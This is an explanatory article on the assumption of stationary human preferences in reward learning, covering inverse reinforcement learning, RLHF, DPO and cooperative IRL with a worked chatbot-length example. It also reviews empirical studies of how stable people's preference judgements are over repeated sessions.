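# The assumption of stationary preferences in reward learning and preference data

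## What does it mean to assume that preferences are fixed?

Reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they choose or do. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing a system might do, and developers then train an AI system to act so that the number is high. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits it to human judgements of a model's answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that both IRL and RLHF represent human preferences as a reward function, and that most alignment methods treat those preferences as fixed.

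Preferences are static, or stationary, when the reward function behind them does not depend on when a person makes the judgement. Few researchers take this literally. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts the fixed numerical return assumed in reinforcement learning with human preferences, which "constantly drift". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise acknowledges that a person's criteria may shift as they gain experience or take up new goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider the assumption reasonable for systems that interact with people over fairly short periods. Stationarity is therefore an approximation, and how much harm it does depends on what changed and why.

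### A year of comparisons

Suppose a company asks raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, to judge its chatbot's answers. For each prompt, a rater sees a short answer and a long one and picks the better of the two. In January, raters pick the long answer in 40% of comparisons. That share climbs through the year to 90% in December.

The figures are hypothetical, but it is realistic that raters would respond to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew of this kind. Lambert suggests that raters favor long answers because they can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly.

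Each pick is a preference comparison, and RLHF uses many of them to change a chatbot in three stages. The company starts with a language model that can already answer questions. It first collects comparisons across many prompts, then fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces the score. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method others copied, Lambert puts the data for the reward model at about 33,000 prompts.

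In the last stage, the company trains the chatbot against the reward model. This changes the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A chatbot's policy maps each prompt to a probability distribution over possible responses, so in practice the policy is the language model itself. The model writes responses to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Human judgement enters this stage only through the reward model, so if the raters made their comparisons in January, the chatbot learns to satisfy the preferences they had in January.

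The reward model is an estimate of the reward function, which supposedly underlies the raters' choices but which nobody observes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. RLHF is no longer the only method developers use after a language model's initial training on text. For mathematics and code, they increasingly use rewards that a program can check. Human comparisons matter most for tone, style and other qualities that are hard to write down, and people could plausibly change their minds about these qualities.

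### From scores to choices

A reward model needs some rule that connects its scores to what raters pick. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The reward margin m is the difference between the scores of the two responses:

m = r(x, long) − r(x, short)

and the probability that a rater prefers the long answer is the logistic function of that margin:

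P(long preferred to short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of zero gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers the long answer. A margin of 2.2 gives the December figure of 90%, since exp(−2.2) is about 0.11 and 1 / 1.11 is about 0.90. The January figure of 40% corresponds to a margin of about −0.4, a slight preference for the short answer. Fitting a reward model means finding scores whose margins make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies as logistic regression on reward differences.

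Only the difference counts. Scores of 2.2 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 7.2 and 5.

Time appears nowhere in the formula. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the omission explicit by writing a second version, the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward carries a date. Stationarity is then the claim that the date makes no difference:

r(x, y, t) = r(x, y) for all t

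If preferences are fixed, a given pair of answers has one margin, and raters should choose the long answer at the same rate in any month. The variable t can also stand for a period much shorter than a year. Lambert mentions raters whose preferences shift while they label many examples in a row. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) examines the gap between people's judgements when they first read advice and their judgements after acting on it. The paper identifies a central premise of RLHF, that people can give stable judgements on the spot. A rater who prefers the long answer on Monday but, after trying to follow it, wishes on Friday for the short one is a counterexample even without any cultural change.

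Stationarity does not require raters to agree with one another, since a population split 60 to 40 can stay that way indefinitely. Nor does it require any one rater to be consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater still picks the lower-scoring option one time in ten when the scores differ by 2.2. With 100 comparisons a month and an unchanging 90% rate, the observed share would typically vary by about three percentage points by chance. A rise from 40% to 90% is far outside that range, but smaller changes are easy to mistake for noise, and a model that does not include time can only treat them as noise. Son and colleagues note that, under standard methods, preference changes captured in the dataset appear as label noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), whose title reflects the same worry, criticises treating a judgement from one session as a stable target.

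### Preferences, labels and the things compared

At least three different events could have caused the single line on the company's chart to rise, and only one of them is a change in what people value.

Preference drift is a change over time in how the same people value the same options, so r(x, y, t) changes with t even when x and y stay the same. For example, raters who tended to prefer short answers in January may later want more detail, and would then choose differently if they saw the January pairs again.

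Label drift is any change over time in the labels given to the same comparison. Preference drift normally causes it, but so do new instructions that tell raters to reward completeness, or a new team of raters with different tastes, even though no individual has changed their mind. Researchers do not always distinguish label drift from preference drift. Son and colleagues list a change in the demographics of the people asked as one reason preferences shift, and a single function r(x, y, t) fitted to everybody's labels would reflect both changes in who is asked and changes in what individuals prefer. Preferences can also change without changing the labels. For example, a paid rater who follows a rulebook closely may come to dislike long answers but keep choosing them. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

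Input shift is a change in the prompts and responses that raters compare, while the rule they judge by stays the same. Suppose that in both January and December, raters choose the long answer 40% of the time for simple factual questions and 90% of the time for how-to questions. If the January batch contained only factual questions and the December batch only how-to questions, the share of long answers chosen would rise from 40% to 90% even though the reward function was stationary. The responses can also shift. For example, the long answers in December might be more accurate and better organised, and raters might choose them more often for that reason.

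This last possibility is hard to exclude even with good data, because longer responses also tend to have more substance. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed site for comparing language models, describes an attempt to address this on LMArena, a similar public site. Researchers there added response length and formatting to the statistical model behind the ranking. The ranking changed, but they could not tell whether style was biasing voters or was a real sign of quality.

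In practice, changes in models can be partly separated from changes in the people judging them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) asked which of the two explains complaints about declining chatbots. They used data from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and either pick the better one or declare both bad. Absolute verdicts on the models drifted over time, while relative comparisons held steady. The drift also appeared for open-weight models, whose published weights don't change. It was common to all the models, since adjusting each model's results for month effects estimated from other models' pairs removed it. This suggests that the judges changed. But a public site may have different visitors from month to month, so the result is stronger evidence of label drift than of preference drift.

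Both parts of that finding can be true under the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. If people become more demanding and lower every answer's score by the same amount, that difference doesn't change. A reward model fitted only to choices between answers would be unaffected, but one fitted to thumbs-up ratings would reflect the full change.

### Change that happens anyway, and change that a model causes

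Some of the change would have happened without the chatbot, and the chatbot may have caused some of it. Either kind of cause can affect preferences, labels or inputs.

| What changes in the example | Without the chatbot's involvement | Because of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters' preferences | Raters take up work that calls for more detail | A year of reading long answers teaches raters to expect them |
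| Labels only, with preferences unchanged | The company rewrites its instructions | Raters paste the pair into the chatbot and copy its verdict |
| The prompts and responses compared | A school term begins and students ask harder questions | Training on earlier labels improves the long answers |

An induced preference is one that a person holds because of exposure to a model or recommender, as with the raters who have learnt to expect long answers. Identifying one requires a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed without that exposure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses the "natural evolution" of a person's reward function, which is the course it would take under a policy that always does nothing. Since that course is uncertain, the paper treats it as a probability distribution over possible histories,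 and a policy influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution. To apply this definition, the company would compare the year that happened with the same year without the chatbot. If the raters would have come to prefer long answers anyway, their preference has changed but the chatbot did not induce it. The definition is hard to apply because the company observes only the year with the chatbot.

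A model can also change the preference data without changing the raters' preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an optimised policy can alter the distribution of future comparisons, because the next round of raters judges the new policy's outputs. This is input shift caused by a model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training signal in RLHF as dynamic when developers collect preferences repeatedly, when they retrain the reward model as the policy's outputs change, or when policy and evaluator develop together. All of this can happen while the raters' own reward function stays fixed, so a change in the reward model doesn't prove that preferences have changed.

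The cause of a change in preferences matters even if the chart looks the same. When preferences change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the January estimate becomes outdated. The reward model still assigns the long answer a margin of −0.4, so the policy trained on it writes short answers, although nine in ten raters would now prefer the long one. This is an ordinary error, and the company can in principle measure its size by asking the raters again.

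Suppose instead that the chatbot wrote long answers all year and its users came to like them. When the company asks again in December, the long answer wins 90% of the time. The chatbot is a success by December's preferences, partly because it changed them, but the same long answers lose six times in ten by the preferences people held before they used it. More labels won't settle which judgment is right, because the raters reported their preferences accurately in both January and December.

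Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would always want to see them, so no policy satisfies both preferences. The ambiguity depends on a real conflict. If the share in the running example had gone from 60% to 90%, the long answer would have won by either standard, and it would matter much less who or what changed the share.

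The same difficulty can arise without influence. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Even if the assistant did nothing to change her mind, somebody has to decide whether it should follow her earlier or later preference. If the assistant did influence her, its conduct also helped shape the preferences she now judges it by. Influence can be welcome, however. Carroll and colleagues show that it can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's. The chatbot's users, too, may have learnt over the year to follow explanations that they would once have skipped.

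## Where do the standard methods assume a fixed reward?

The standard training objectives treat raters' preferences as fixed because they have no variable for the date of a comparison. A company that trains a chatbot on a year of comparisons therefore makes this assumption without ever having to choose it. Each method drops the date at a different step.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually works with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. A person moves through the states and tries to collect as much reward as possible, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement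 learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead try to recover the reward from behaviour they assume is optimal.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The value of each state is then

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix and the powers of P track where the person is likely to be after one step, two steps and so on. Time does appear here, as a count of steps, but the R in the hundredth term is the same R as in the first.

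The policy is optimal if no other action would lead to better states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the resulting condition, in which P_a is the transition matrix for always taking action a:

(P_a − P)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action a

The observer knows P and P_a, so R is the only unknown, and a single R has to satisfy every inequality. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, so Ng and Russell add a heuristic that favours the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. The heuristic chooses only among fixed rewards, so it cannot select a sequence of different ones.

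People rarely behave optimally, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by making better routes more probable instead of certain. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route ζ by 22 counts f(ζ), such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and gave each count a weight in a list θ:

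P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) makes the probabilities of the possible routes add up to one. Fitting θ means finding the value that makes the recorded routes most probable. At that value, the average counts the model predicts match the averages in the data. Given where the trips started and ended, the 12 weeks of choices affect θ only through those averages. A driver who took the interstate for six weeks and then avoided it for six would yield the same θ as one who alternated throughout.

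A single θ for all drivers and all weeks worked fairly well. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes in the test set, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. But the test trips came from the same 12 weeks as the training trips, so the result provides little evidence about whether the weights would hold a year later.

Ziebart and colleagues planned to add features such as time of day and weather, which could explain why drivers avoid a particular road only in rush hour. The reward would still be fixed, because the weight on "this road at rush hour" would be constant. A fixed function can accommodate any change that follows an observable condition, as long as that condition is one of its inputs. But when people change their minds, the calendar date is often the only observable marker of the change.

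### A reward that is unknown but constant

In the methods above, a passive observer watches a person who acts as if alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot has to learn θ from what the human does, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

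The robot is uncertain about θ, and its belief can change at every step, but θ itself stays fixed. The game draws θ once, together with the initial state, from a set that the formal definition describes as "possible static reward parameters".

In one of their examples, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ fixed. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.8, the human makes two paperclips, and the robot makes 90 more, worth 72. If θ had fallen to 0.3 before the robot's turn, those paperclips would be worth only 27, while 90 staples would have been worth 63. The robot would not detect the change, because it acts alone during its turn and gets no further evidence about θ.

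The fixed parameter θ makes the problem much easier to solve. Finding the best joint plan for two agents with private information can, in general, take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker and a hidden state, which is exponentially easier. The reduction relies on the human having only one piece of private information, the θ observed at the start. If θ kept changing, the human would keep receiving new private information.

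### Pooled comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a method that Christiano and colleagues had published in 2017 and applied it to large language models. Their labellers chose the best of four texts. With two texts, their objective becomes the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Write yᵢ⁺ for the response that the rater picked in comparison i, yᵢ⁻ for the other one, and σ for the logistic function. The reward model is the r that maximises

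L(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

Each comparison adds one term to L, with the same form and weight whatever its date, so shuffling the dates leaves L unchanged. Suppose raters compare the same long and short answers 100 times in January and 100 times in December, and pick the long one 40 times in January and 90 times in December. L then contains 130 terms for choosing the long answer and 70 for choosing the short one, the same as if raters had picked the long answer 65 times in each month.

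Adding up the terms also requires an assumption about where labels come from. A company that collects data in rounds shows raters the outputs of its latest model, which earlier labels helped to train. The probability of the whole record is then a product in which comparison i contributes two factors:

P(pair i | everything before it) × P(label i | pair i, r)

The first factor doesn't contain r, so it doesn't affect which r is best. Earlier models may therefore influence which answers raters see without invalidating the formula. If they also influence how a rater judges a given pair, the second factor is wrong because it leaves out the history.

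A reward model trained on text from the starting model can become unreliable once the policy writes very differently, which is a form of input shift. To address this in their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. On one of the two summarisation datasets, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained without the newer labels. Each retraining started from the original language model with a new final layer and went once through all the labels collected so far, so a label from the first batch counted as much as one from the last. This adapted the reward model to new text but did not make the reward depend on time.

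### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Son and colleagues give the derivation in brief. It begins with the last stage of RLHF, which looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

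π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x)

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward margin between two responses. Substituting that margin into L gives an objective that contains only the policy:

L(π) = Σᵢ log σ( τ log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − τ log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)] )

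There is no longer a reward model, but the sum still weights all dates equally, so one policy now has to account for every label, as one reward did before. When τ = 1, fitting January's labels means multiplying the starting model's odds of writing the long answer instead of the short one by two thirds, while fitting December's means multiplying them by nine. A single policy can have only one multiplier, so it cannot fit both months.

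### Four commitments

The objectives combine several commitments, which a developer could in principle relax separately:

- One set of parameters covers all dates. The parameters are R or θ in IRL, the reward model's weights in RLHF and the policy's weights in DPO. A company that refitted its reward model each month on that month's labels alone would relax this commitment between months, though not within them.
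- Earlier policies affect the labels only through the responses that raters see. Induced preferences break this commitment, and retraining on fresh labels does not restore it.
- Disagreement over time is noise. There is plenty of ordinary disagreement for a real change to hide in. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They sent 5% of queries to five different labellers to estimate disagreement, but this measures differences between people and cannot reveal one person's change of mind.
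- The reward stays frozen while the policy trains. In the version without new labels, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy for two million episodes against a reward model they had fitted once. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can amount to judging a person's whole future by the reward function they had at the start. DPO has no reward model to freeze, but in its offline form it freezes the dataset.

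### Why researchers accept them

The most practical reason is that labels are expensive. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons for summarisation. Spread evenly over a year, that would leave 5,000 for each monthly reward model. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it would be about three and a half times as large. The value of pooling labels over time depends on the task. When they trained models to continue a text in a positive tone, people preferred the model trained on 20,000 comparisons to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time. For a task like that, a company could probably discard old labels with little loss.

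When the reward is fixed, "the best policy" also clearly means the one with the highest expected reward. If the reward changes, a developer would have to settle conflicts like the one between Alice's earlier and later requests about food before deciding which policy is best.

Mathematical guarantees often depend on the same simplification. The maximum-entropy fitting problem is convex when actions have predictable results, as they do on a road map, so a standard search can find the best θ. Once the average counts match, the learner also earns as much reward as the drivers did, even if its estimate of θ is wrong, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those counts and the weights stay constant. If the driver who took the interstate for six weeks and avoided it for six really did change preferences, a learner that takes the interstate half the time throughout matches the driver's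 averages but chooses the wrong road half the time. Proofs that allow for drift need another assumption in place of constant weights, and Son and colleagues assume a limit on how much the reward can change.

Researchers also want to reuse learned rewards. Ziebart and colleagues point out that learned road preferences can generalise to road networks outside the training data, which a memorised list of routes could not do. This works only if the preferences stay the same on the new network.

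Economists have a more principled defence of assuming fixed preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for the causes of changed behaviour in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. They thought that appealing to changed tastes explained very little, because it can explain any behaviour after the fact. In one of their examples, listening to music makes people better at appreciating it. They then listen more because they get more from each hour, even though their underlying tastes are the same.

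The raters who come to like long answers could fit this account if they always valued understanding and a year of practice made long explanations easier to follow. But the stable function would then need the rater's skill as an input, and an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Without it, the reward for the same long answer changes over the year. Stigler and Becker's argument therefore supports a fixed function, but one with more variables than reward models normally include.

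### Principles, rubrics and tests

Developers now take part of their training signal from sources other than human raters, such as AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses, often against written principles. In constitutional AI, a well-known example, a model also criticises and revises its own answers and is then trained on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such methods as a step towards aligning systems with explicit standards of good assistance instead of preferences. They argue that ordinary RLHF already does this to some extent, because annotators usually judge how well a response meets a criterion such as helpfulness rather than report what they would want as users. If they are right, the target may change less than people's tastes do.

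An AI judge with frozen weights makes the stationarity assumption true of the labels, apart from randomness in its output, because it applies the same rule in December as in January. But its labels alone can't show whether people still agree with that rule. Replacing the judge with a newer model may cause label drift overnight.

Methods that use rubrics or written principles also assume fixed preferences, but record them in a document. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, and a criterion such as "explains every step" will keep favouring long answers until somebody removes it. Developers can at least read and revise a document, whereas a change in preferences halfway through a year of pooled comparisons is hard to find in a reward model's weights. Revising the text may not be enough, though, because the judge learned how to interpret words such as "thorough" from text and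 labels produced before its training ended.

Verifiable rewards, which a program can check, come closest to removing the problem of changing preferences. The correct answer to an arithmetic question does not change, and software tests remain valid until someone wants the software to do something else. But a company training a model still needs another source of reward for length and style.

Users could also state their preferences when they use the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate learning how to assist from learning what each user wants. A principle such as "give the level of detail the user asks for" could remain valid all year in the running example, because each request would supply the current preference. This relaxes the assumption for anything users say explicitly. When they don't mention length, the chatbot uses a default that still comes from labels, a document or a judge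 from an earlier date.

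## Why do preference data change over time?

An outdated default matters only if people would now answer differently, and even then, how to respond depends on why their answers changed. Suppose a rater who chose the short answer in January chooses the long one in June. If she has learnt that short answers leave out steps she needs, the company should probably follow her new label, but if she was too tired to read both answers, the company should ignore it. Nine sources could produce such a change, and each would leave a different pattern in the data if it acted alone.

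| Source | What changes | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary inconsistency | Labels only | A rater answers the same pair differently, about as often after an hour as after a month |
| Fatigue | Labels only | Answers become more random, or rely on fewer criteria, as a session goes on and recover after a break |
| Learning what one wants | Preferences | Answers change quickly over a rater's early comparisons and then settle |
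| Reflective change of values | Preferences | One rater's answers shift on many related pairs and stay shifted |
| Outside events | Usually preferences | Many raters shift on the same topic soon after the same date |
| Turnover among raters | Labels only | The average moves while each rater's own answers hold steady |
| Revised instructions | Labels only | Labels jump when the new instructions take effect, mostly on the criteria they mention |
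| Rising standards as responses improve | Absolute ratings, and sometimes preferences | Scores for an unchanged answer fall, while choices between two unchanged answers may hold steady |
| Influence by models | Preferences, labels or both | Raters who have used a model more shift further than those who have used it less |

Random choice alone could not have taken the long answer from 40% to 90%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which a parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. For two answers, it adds β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

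P(long preferred to short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βm))

When β is zero, the rater picks at random. If tiredness cuts β from 1 to 0.5, the share choosing the long answer falls from 90% to 75% when the margin is 2.2, and rises from 40% to 45% when the margin is −0.4. Shares move towards 50% but never cross it, so a new majority for the long answer must have another cause. Turnover would produce one if the company gradually replaced its January raters with people who choose the long answer nine times in ten.

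Outside events can change preferences without changing anyone's values. After news reports about a chatbot that invented legal citations, for example, raters might start to prefer answers with sources. They would care about accuracy as much as before but trust an unsourced answer less.

Passing states are harder to classify. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and judgement of risk. A hungry rater may really want something different, but only until they eat. If such states occur evenly through the year, their effects look like momentary inconsistency in the data. Kanwal and Tran also describe evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Labelling could therefore create some of the preferences it is meant to record.

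### Asking the same people again

Separating these sources requires asking the same person to make the same comparison more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes.

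This design rules out several of the sources of change in the table, because the instructions stayed the same, no chatbot wrote the options, and the researchers could compare each participant's earlier and later answers. The main remaining explanations are momentary inconsistency, fatigue, learning and reflection.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and 132 did so in all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average and spanned up to two weeks. Each had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that participants would not recognise them. Two of the six had few trade-offs, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

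Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. Response stability is the share of times a participant gave their most common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten would score 80%. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison had more trade-offs. The measure somewhat overstates stability when there are few repeats. A participant who tossed a coin each time would score about 66% over six presentations, since one side usually comes up more often.

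Model stability concerns how a participant seems to weigh the features. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. If p_obs is the share on which the models agree and p_exp the share expected by chance, model stability is

(p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

so two models that agree on 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, score 0.6. A participant can have unstable responses and a stable model, for instance by wavering on close calls while giving each feature the same weight throughout.

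Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted model | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features from the start, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a more complex model, then narrowed it in the same way |
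| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and substantially changed their relative importance |

The boundary between stable and unstable models may be less clear than the table suggests. The published formula for a participant's overall model stability adds up the scores for consecutive sessions without averaging them. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the models of participants who attended fewer sessions would tend to look less stable.

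Keswani and colleagues then trained a Bradley-Terry model, with a neural network producing the scores, on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

They also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors grew with the number of comparisons since training when the model was trained on session one, three or four. For session two, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The growth was small. In their regression for models trained on session one, the error starts at about 0.24 for the least stable group and 0.14 for the most stable. Assuming the regression uses a natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in comparisons since training adds about 0.03 for the least stable group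 and 0.01 for the most stable. The error therefore depended much more on which group a participant was in than on the number of comparisons since training.

### Does instability mean that values changed?

Most of these results could have appeared even if every participant's values had stayed fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a constant margin of 1.4 departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, and one with a constant margin of 2.8 about 6% of the time, which matches the observed range of 6–20%. The response stability score also combines repeats within a session with repeats several days apart, so it doesn't distinguish a slip from a lasting change.

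Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it was greater when participants found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because they defined a comparison as difficult when the two patients' estimated scores were close, and a fixed Bradley-Terry reward also predicts more reversals in that case.

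The 0.16 gap in error has a similar problem. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, any model that always predicts the same answer will be wrong at least 20% of the time. The people whom the researchers had sorted as inconsistent were therefore bound to be harder to predict, whether or not their values had changed.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report an earlier experiment that gives more direct evidence about close calls. They also used kidney choices but asked people to complete ten sessions in two weeks. After excluding people who answered fewer than 300 questions, they had 19 participants in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed which patient should get the kidney. On three controversial comparisons,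 they did so 86–88% of the time.

Participants in that study also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds rather than six, so rushing probably does not explain most of the reversals. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients. An indifferent person can choose different patients on different days without changing how they decide.

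They also tested how much disagreement comes from fitting a model to only one session of answers. They simulated answers to the comparisons that participants had seen by applying, with perfect consistency, a rule that ranked the features in a fixed order. They then trained a model on each session of simulated answers. In the larger study, these models agreed across sessions on about 89% of all possible comparisons, while models trained on real participants' answers agreed on about 80%. Limited data could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a participant's models.

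Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. But their simulated participant made choices without any randomness. A simulation with fixed weights and some random choice would also have produced less than 89% agreement, perhaps as little as 80%, and would have been a better test of whether anyone's weights had changed.

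Two findings from Keswani and colleagues are harder to explain by noise, because constant noise should cause as much disagreement after two days as after eight. Agreement between a participant's models fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12), and errors grew after training. In the least stable group, the measured shift in feature importance also correlated with the session number at 0.74, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall, and random variation in the fitted models would also make it rise.

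Something probably changed over the sessions, but not necessarily people's values. The two groups with stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature. Keswani and colleagues point out that mental fatigue could have led people to save effort by looking only at what matters most. The change could also reflect how people form a preference, starting with many considerations and settling on a few. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from settled judgement, but the choices could be identical in both cases.

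At the end, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers named more features as relevant than their choices seemed to use. This fits fatigue slightly better than a considered decision that the other features don't matter, but people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Using fewer features, for either reason, doesn't easily explain the least stable group, whose models stayed complex throughout. Their growing errors could come from real changes in priorities or from less careful answers in later sessions.

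### Ratings of chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. When their original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (59%). Some of the changes may have been small, since participants could also answer "about the same".

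A figure of 68% looks much worse than the kidney results, but the measures differ. Someone who picks their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice on two occasions with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Excluding the "about the same" answers, the level of inconsistency is at the upper end of the range in the kidney study. The sample is too small to say much more, and separating noise from drift would require a retest at a second interval as well as after three days.

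Numerical scores can also vary widely. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar items, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. That percentage overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and response, and people can reasonably score different responses differently.

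The strictest check also required the same model, which left 44 cases. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real preference to report. They classed 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A rater might see that reply as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

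The researchers acknowledge that these labels are their own interpretations of the content, and they examined only inconsistent cases. The figures therefore don't measure how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general. They do show that one person's score can change a lot even when a change of values is very implausible, since few people revise their principles about greetings.

Annotator inconsistency can also affect the average label. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If a company's new raters were less consistent than its old ones, its harm ratings could fall even though nobody had become more tolerant of harmful requests.

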